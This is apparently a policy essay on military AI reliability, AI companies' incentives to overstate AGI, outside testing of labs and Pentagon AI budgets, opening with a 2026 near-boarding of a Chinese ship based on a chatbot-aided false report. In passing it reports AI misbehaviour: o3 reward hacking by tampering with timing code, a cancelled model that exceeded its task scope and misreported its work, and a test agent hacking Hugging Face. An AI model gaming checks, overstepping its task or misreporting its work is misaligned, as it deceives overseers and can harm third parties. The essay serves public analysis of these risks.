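In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an American intelligence analyst had produced it with the help of AI, relying on a chatbot to read a manifest, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

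The analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites CNN as reporting that the analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and then had AI turn the findings into a report. The second step may have done as much damage as the first, because a guess that would look shaky in a chat window looks like everything else commanders read once it is in a properly formatted intelligence report. Officials apparently learned only at the last moment that AI had been involved.

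CNN relied on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not responded when the story came out, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. These gaps make it impossible to tell whether a leading model or an outdated one made the mistake, or whether the manifest was so ambiguous that a person might have misread it too. Only one source gave the opinion that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident, but nobody knows how China would have reacted.

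Despite these gaps, the incident is good evidence of automation bias and of weak checks further up the chain. A human review stopped the operation, but only after planes had taken off. The military also seems to have lacked common rules for such work. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to give three million personnel access to leading models at every level of classification.

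The Army also wants AI that acts on its own. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes Army documents about a new program called ECHOTRIBBLE. It would use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, to move through an enemy's computer networks and "neutralize" targets, for example by disabling or deleting them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" given how current AI is known to fail. Krueger is not an AGI skeptic, so people who disagree about AGI's arrival can share this concern. Officials had just enough time to reread the report about the ship, but they might have no time to intervene if an agent deleted files on the wrong network.

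### What controlled tests measure

Incidents can't show how often models fail, because nobody reports the thousands of manifests that a chatbot read correctly. Controlled tests are better for measuring failure rates.

In 2024 Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published *τ-bench*, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests and has to follow a company's rules. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single try. The researchers estimated that its chance of completing the same task on all of eight tries was under 25 percent.

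The gap between the two scores means that on at least a third of the tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its scores don't show how they would do, but a single try can hide inconsistency in a better model too. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right on one try but only 87 right on every try, someone who asked each question once would count three weak spots instead of 13.

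A model can also fail by cheating, which means reaching its goal in a way the user didn't allow. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one example, it tampered with the code that timed its program. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, it cheated in under 1 percent of runs. In the research tasks, the model could see the code that scored its work, which probably made cheating easier.

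A model can look trustworthy on one task and not on another, so the military would have to test it on the job it is meant to do. Even a low rate of cheating would be a problem at scale. If the Army ran an agent 1,000 times a day and it cheated in 1 percent of runs, that would be ten incidents a day. An offensive cyber agent would have plenty of opportunities to cheat, for instance by going through a hospital's network if that was the easiest way to reach its target.

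### How a capable model can be unreliable

Models that prove famous conjectures can still be unreliable at ordinary work, because a model's best attempt can be far better than its typical one, and in mathematics it is mostly the best attempt that matters. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on only one attempt in ten, and a computer can check every attempt. After 44 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99 percent, and the failures have only used computing time. A commander deciding whether to board a ship gets one attempt and has no program to check the answer.

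AI is less reliable on longer tasks because errors compound. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task correctly is then *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
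| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would fail at almost two out of three 100-step tasks. If it got each step right 99.999 percent of the time, it would fail at one in 1,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that a similar formula fit METR's data on AI agents fairly well. METR rates programming and research tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In Ord's model, each additional hour of work cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of finishing an eight-hour task, it would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes, and 99.9 percent of the time only on tasks of about 40 seconds. An AI reported to be capable of a day's work may therefore still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised on an important ten-minute task.

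The calculation is too pessimistic about agents that check their own work. An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of its errors has a real error rate of 0.1 percent, which raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent. Good agents do this routinely in programming, where they can run the code to see whether it works. Checking helps less when the mistake is a false belief about the world. An agent that wrongly believes a ship is carrying nuclear components can do every later step perfectly and still produce a false report.

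### Falling error rates and human error

People who expect AGI soon reasonably reply that these problems are temporary. METR found in March 2025 that the length of tasks the best models could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In Ord's model, doubling that length means halving the error rate per hour of work. Cutting errors per step from 1 percent to Martell's 0.001 percent is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten halvings. That would take almost six years at the seven-month pace, or about three years if progress were twice as fast.

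This is only a rough guide, since the last errors may be harder to remove than the first. Self-driving cars performed impressively in demonstrations many years before companies could remove the safety driver. Still, a skeptic who points to today's error rates should say how long they are likely to last. Martell was warning about a chatbot that regularly invented facts, and a planner who still judged AI by that chatbot in 2026 would be badly wrong about what the best models can do.

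The other reply is that humans also make mistakes. In 1993, American intelligence made much the same kind of mistake as in 2026, without using a chatbot. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict. Their concern about prediction is reasonable. An officer who has worked with an analyst for years knows what she tends to get wrong, and her colleagues will often make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day. But a military that refuses to use AI still needs people to do the work, so it has to compare the two. If a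 translator misses one threat in 20 and a model misses one in 50, keeping the translator will also lead to deaths.

The number of decisions matters too. Suppose analysts have time to read 200 manifests a day and wrongly flag 2 percent of them, which is four false alarms. An AI that reads 10,000 a day and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent would produce 50. If one of those 10,000 ships was carrying nuclear components and the AI flagged it, any given alarm would still have only a 2 percent chance of being the right one. The AI is more accurate than the analysts and finds a ship they probably wouldn't have checked, but acting on its alarms without a second look would be reckless.

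### Why this matters more for deployment than for timing

Whether a model is reliable enough depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. A bad first draft of a budget memo wastes a few minutes. Code is fairly safe if engineers test it before using it. A mistake in choosing targets may be irreversible, and the evidence is often too poor for a quick check. The military could reasonably adopt AI quickly for memos and code, and slowly for targeting.

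This incident is awkward for many of the skeptics, because most of them want the Pentagon to adopt today's AI faster, and the analyst who nearly sent troops onto a Chinese ship was more or less doing that. Horowitz and Kahn could fairly answer that they also want AI training and better data systems, which might have prevented the mistake. But adopting AI with those safeguards will be slower and more expensive than handing out chatbots.

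Unreliability is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, although Horowitz and Kahn also cite the weaknesses of current models as a reason to doubt that superintelligence is imminent. It matters somewhat under OpenAI's definition, since a system that can't work unsupervised for an afternoon would not outperform people at most valuable work, but it matters less under definitions based on what a system can do at its best. It also may not slow AI research much, because developers can run many experiments and keep only what works, so unreliable models could still help build reliable ones.

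Unreliability also doesn't offer much protection against misuse. A hacker can send agents against 1,000 companies and profit if they get into ten, so an AI that fails 99 percent of the time could still be very effective for hacking, even though it would be useless for choosing military targets. Failed attempts may alert the defenders, which matters a lot when there is a single well-guarded target, but a criminal can usually move on to the next company.

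## What AI companies gain from bold claims

Officials who want to know what the next AI models will be able to do usually have to ask the companies that sell them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Several skeptics think officials should discount the companies' claims about AGI, because the companies profit if the government believes them.

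### Who profits from AGI stories

In November 2025, Lindsay argued that any discussion of AGI should begin with the incentives to exaggerate it. In his view, predictions of paradise and of apocalypse both help to sell AI. AI companies need enormous sums for data centers, more than $5 trillion by 2030 according to a McKinsey estimate he cites. If AGI could solve every other scientific problem, almost any sum would be worth spending. He suspects that the companies also favor safety rules because the rules would make it harder for upstarts to compete. Fear of losing a race to superintelligence also helps defense contractors and the Pentagon offices that buy from them.

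This is securitization, which he also sees in warnings of cyber war. The Copenhagen scholars who developed the concept in the 1990s stressed that an audience, such as Congress, has to accept the claim that something is a threat before it will agree to emergency spending or secret programs. The concept helps explain how a claim about AGI could become policy, but not whether the claim is true. Such claims can be true, as Winston Churchill's were when he tried to securitize German rearmament in the 1930s.

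Lindsay also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his claims are true. Lindsay thinks much of the talk about AGI is bullshit in this sense.

The AI Now Institute made a broader version of the argument in 2025, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because other priorities can wait if a machine will soon solve every problem. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who argued that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change, so the best hope was to build more data centers and let AI work on the problem. The institute worries that someone could use the same logic to cut federal science funding. It also thinks AGI stories protect the biggest companies, because if larger models are the way to AGI, only companies with enough chips and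 data can get there. It groups warnings of human extinction with these stories because they also portray AI as all-powerful.

Investors may also like the vagueness of the goal. Belsunces Gonçalves emphasizes the role of venture capital funds, which back unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. A broad promise attracts many kinds of investors, and its promoters can revise it after a disappointment much more easily than a company could revise a promise to make a new kind of insulin.

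The AI Now Institute argues persuasively that AGI can crowd out other considerations, but it also exaggerates how soon companies say AGI will arrive. It writes that AI companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", while its own notes cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicting human-level AI in five to ten years.

### Contracts, lobbying and policy requests

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, but it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for a dollar or less per agency for the first year, presumably to get the government used to them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the companies were pitching ideas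 to keep federal contracts coming.

The labs get far more money from investors than from defense contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A defense contract paid up to its $200 million ceiling would cover 1/4,000 of that commitment. If money explains what the labs say about AGI, investors are probably the main audience. Anthropic also risked its Pentagon business in early 2026 when it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk.

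The newer AI labs have quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and Anthropic spent $280,000. By 2025, each was spending about $3 million a year, compared with about $26 million for Meta. Campaign spending is larger, and some of it funds opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that launched with more than $100 million to fight state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

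OpenAI and Anthropic both used the prospect of very powerful AI to justify requests to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, which it said America needed to stay ahead of China. Anthropic predicted that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for stricter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. These requests would have helped the companies, but Anthropic also wanted the government to test AI models, including its own, for national security risks.

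Lindsay's suspicion about safety rules does not fit this record well. OpenAI asked for fewer rules. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 AI safety law, but that law's strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares startups.

### When companies claimed too much

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. The next month, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, although AI improved a great deal in that time.

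Companies can also exaggerate danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. The decision attracted a lot of publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

People also overestimate AI when they have nothing to sell. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) recounts a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI, but believed it had sped them up. Those tools are now out of date, but the mistake shows how a lab's staff could sincerely overstate their progress, particularly if they work with their product all day.

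### When companies claimed too little

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which the company's models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

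METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not claim that its current models had met the threshold.

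A company that always exaggerated its progress would have rounded 1.97 up. A cynic could argue that Anthropic had reasons to round down, because meeting the threshold would bring scrutiny shortly before it sold shares to the public. That is possible, and METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. But a profit motive that can explain both inflated and deflated claims does little to show which one a company has made. This looks to me more like cautious wording than concealment, because the difference in August was small and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

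OpenAI suffered a more obvious loss in September 2026, when it canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope of its assigned tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

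Such claims could be advertising, since "too dangerous to release" can sound like praise. That explanation is somewhat plausible for OpenAI's August announcement, reported in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), that it had paused parts of Astra's development because the model had become so good at hacking. It is much less plausible for GPT-6.1, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Few companies would choose to advertise what happened in July, either, when an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to X-Risk Daily, the hack surprised officials, and OpenAI said it would slow down while it overhauled its research systems. It still launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

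That September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the harm their products already do. It may well have that effect, but she also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the warnings, which makes it harder to argue that the warnings were meant to attract investment.

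Some employees have made personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that former employees could keep their shares. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned the same year and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His resignation is weaker evidence of sacrifice because he soon joined Anthropic. Even if both men are sincere, they could be wrong about how close AGI is.

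### How much a motive should count

A claim is good evidence when the speaker would be much less likely to make it if it were false. A financial motive weakens the evidence because it gives the speaker a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near, and then a lab announces that it is. How much the official should raise that estimate depends on how much more likely the lab is to make the announcement when it is true than when it is false. The numbers below are invented.

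| Type of lab | Chance it says so if AGI is near | Chance it says so if AGI is not near | Official's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Eager to sell | 95% | 76% | 24% |
| Indifferent to the truth | 100% | 100% | 20% |

If labs are bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, making claims without caring whether they are true, their announcements should leave the official's estimate at 20 percent. The estimate should fall below that only if labs are more likely to announce AGI when it isn't near. This could be true of a failing company that needs cash, but it would be strange as a general rule. An official who distrusts the labs should therefore ignore their announcements and look at other evidence, which may still point to AGI. Lindsay avoids the mistake of treating motive as proof. He bases his near-zero odds mainly on the view that AGI stories misunderstand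 what human intelligence is, an argument that doesn't depend on the labs' motives.

The same reasoning gives extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker. Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly and plays it down, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown the month before. The prospectus is more direct about having AI build better AI, which Mowshowitz considers the core of the business plan. So Anthropic softened its warnings for investors but kept its claims about fast progress. Investors like fast progress, but they can also sue over false statements in a prospectus, which they usually can't do over an essay.

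Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. After publishing his essay, he started an investment fund that bets on AI, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to persuade people that AGI is coming, but someone who already believed that would also have reason to start such a fund.

### What skeptics gain

Skeptics have interests too, though mostly smaller ones. Money that the government doesn't spend on preparing for AGI could go to ships, missiles or drones, whose manufacturers also lobby. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it gains if officials doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. CNAS, which has published several of the skeptical commentaries, lists both defense contractors and technology companies among its donors. Scholars who study how organizations adopt technology can expect more grants and invitations if governments decide that adoption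 matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor have sold many copies of their book, *AI Snake Oil*.

Schmidt has had interests on both sides. In August 2025, months after the remarks about climate change that the AI Now Institute criticized, he and Selina Xu urged Silicon Valley in The New York Times to stop fixating on AGI and make better use of existing AI. His drone company had agreed in July to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones. Selling drones is as much a reason to dismiss Schmidt as selling AI is to dismiss Altman. But I don't think it makes the article wrong, and much of it resembles the arguments of Horowitz and Kahn, who don't own a drone company.

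### What outside testing adds

AI companies don't always trust each other's claims about AGI. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft and OpenAI once had an agreement that defined AGI as AI able to make $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had.

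The best outside checks make a company's motives irrelevant. For example, if a lab publishes a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify, anyone can check it. Most claims that matter to defense officials are harder to check, because they concern unreleased models or the pace of research inside a company.

The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about the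 difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Lindsay had warned that data on AI progress are "highly interpreted and contested", and this range supports him. But every figure in the range is above one, so the uncertainty is about how much progress sped up. Outsiders without shares in Anthropic had also guessed too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

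In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who works 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run. An official who heard only the staff's figure could easily have formed a much more dramatic picture than METR's.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company with competitors, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, so it has some reason to maintain good relations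 with them. The terms of a review can also favor the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that testing is also getting harder as models improve. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an option METR lacks. A subpoena could let lawmakers read the redacted evidence without giving it to the company's competitors.

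## Whether preparing for AGI takes resources from AI that works today

Officials who can't check the labs' claims still have to decide how much money and time to spend in case those claims are true. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, September 2025), Horowitz and Kahn warn that Washington could pursue AGI, which may never exist, and neglect AI it could use now. Budgets and adoption records show little sign of this trade-off in money, but officials' attention is harder to measure.

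### The case for adoption first

Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea that the AI race has a finish line where the winner shuts out every rival, partly because nobody agrees where the line is. They also thought the models of 2025, including the newly released GPT-5, still had many of the weaknesses of 2022's models, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. They doubt that whoever invents a technology can keep the gains from it. For example, a German engineer, Nikolaus Otto, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company whose main innovations were in production.

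Horowitz and Kahn want the government to train public employees of all kinds to use general chatbots and tools made for their own jobs, and to recognize automation bias. Agencies could start cheaply, since the labs were offering their products for almost nothing. Fixing the government's data would be harder, because agencies have spent decades storing it in separate systems. Washington would also need better hardware and more computing power, and they expect procurement to cost billions of dollars over a few years, especially at the Pentagon. They would also expand the National AI Research Resource, which is meant to give academics computing power and tools that only big companies can afford.

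Many of the uses they have in mind are mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need repairs or processing acquisition paperwork. They hope that if the government got AI working in its own bureaucracy, companies would learn from its example. They cite estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and surveys in which 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production. These figures are good evidence that adoption needs work, but they also suggest that a government that rushed to adopt AI would waste a lot of money.

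Horowitz and Kahn concede that some of the best policies for using AI would also bring AGI closer. Their examples are support for AI research, the investment required by the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, and new power infrastructure. They object only to pursuing AGI at the expense of adopting existing AI, so their warning matters most if someone is doing that or is likely to.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

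The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to proposing that the government shift resources to AGI. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before nearly all others. That could have created a direct trade-off, because a factory making parts for both a data center and a missile would have had to fill the data center's order first.

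In early 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, called for several such programs at once in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president. It proposed that a general run an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and that a national infrastructure bank lend money for larger projects. It argued that the country could afford several attempts because AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware. The memo doesn't give a total cost, so that claim is hard to assess.

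Congress did not include the Commission's idea in the defense act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 of the act set up the planning committee instead. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort that he called comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, and it has no mandate to build AGI.

Private investors have meanwhile funded a race to AGI on a much larger scale than the original Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone has committed about $800 billion to computing. A federal program the size of the original would therefore add little. Most of the money going into AGI was also never available for military logistics software, because investors would not have spent it on that.

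### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's requests for AI and drones grew enormously between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Purpose | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | AI | $1.8 billion | Requested |
| 2026 | AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| 2026 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Requested |
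| 2027 | AI supercomputers and data centers | $29.5 billion | Requested |

The categories change from year to year, so the growth looks larger than it was. The 2025 figure comes from Defense Tech Insights (2025) and uses a narrow definition of AI. The 2026 figure, from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), includes $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $2.4 billion for vehicles on and under the water. Together these make up 88 percent of the total.

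The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group tests drones and develops ways for them to work together. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), its budget request was about 240 times what it had received the year before. Some of the increase is existing spending grouped under a new heading. An official told Task & Purpose that the request covers all of the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, and other offices presumably paid for much of this before.

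None of these items is labeled as AGI. DefenseScoop reports that the $29.5 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centers, as the Pentagon tries to use commercial models for jobs such as managing battles, detecting threats and running supply chains. A public crash program of the kind the Commission wanted would be hard to miss, though a classified AGI program would not appear in the public figures and a small unclassified one could be overlooked in the budget documents.

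Drones did have to compete for money in 2026, mainly with traditional weapons. The Pentagon had put all but $1 billion of the drone group's request into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In June two senior Republican senators doubted that such a bill could pass. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded by suggesting cuts to "exquisite weapons and systems" to pay for cheap autonomous ones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems in October. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026), a Defense Daily column, reports that in November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending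 subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass the bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended adding $92 billion to the regular defense budget for drones, munitions, shipbuilding and other priorities. The committee objected to paying for long-term needs with one-time money. It noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. So even if the drone money had arrived, the Pentagon might have been slow to spend it.

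### Replicator and GenAI.mil

Replicator was the kind of practical program that many skeptics favor. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to help counter China. Albon (2024), in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*, reports that Congress's first installment was far less than Hicks had predicted. By the deadline, Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed it in late 2025. Competition with AGI for resources doesn't seem to have contributed to Replicator's troubles, which Defense One (2026) attributes to inconsistent funding, the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon, and congressional criticism of its slow progress.

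The Pentagon adopted chatbots much faster. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that when Trump returned to office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, on what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), more than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel.

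*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that Mazol gave the same figure in September and said about 500,000 people used the tools nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole history, probably because Mazol was using old data.

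User counts don't show whether the work got better, since they also include people like the analyst who used AI and misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. But the Pentagon has begun to offer some of the help that Horowitz and Kahn wanted. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, describes a team that works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to simplify their routine work.

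GenAI.mil also makes it harder to separate AGI from AI that works today. The models the Pentagon built itself reached 80,000 people, while commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI reached more than 20 times as many. All three companies have been trying to build AGI. If investors had not hoped for AGI, the Pentagon would probably have had worse models to adopt.

### Whether China has chosen differently

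Horowitz and Kahn think China has been closer to the right approach. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of AI by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. But these are targets, and a country can reach high adoption without getting much benefit.

Whether China is also pursuing AGI is disputed, partly because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy, but much of his evidence was policy documents that use this term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top, although he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector.

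*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, avoids the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation "AGI". Rong and Hu both worked at China's National Defense University, and Hu had designed the military's first large computer war game. They rejected the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons, and urged readers to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that had it. According to a commentary published with an English translation, the article had no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing on AI later turned to practical matters such as procurement.

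Chinese companies are more open about their goals. DeepSeek's founder has said "our destination is AGI", and the Special Competitive Studies Project counts two Beijing research institutes as national AGI programs. But Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Webster adds that China was building fewer AI data centers than the United States and reportedly leaving many unused, though he acknowledges that Beijing may be pursuing AGI in secret.

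The public evidence suggests that China's government prioritizes adoption while some of its companies aim for AGI. This is only weak support for copying China, because a country with a tenth or less of its rival's computing power has good reason to concentrate on using AI well, whether or not that would be the best strategy for the leading country.

### What adoption and AGI have in common

Adopting today's AI and preparing for AGI both require chips, electricity and skilled people, so a government can often support both with the same money. A new power plant helps whether a data center is training the next model or running one that answers soldiers' questions. The Pentagon could use its AI Arsenal to run today's models now and AGI later, if someone builds it.

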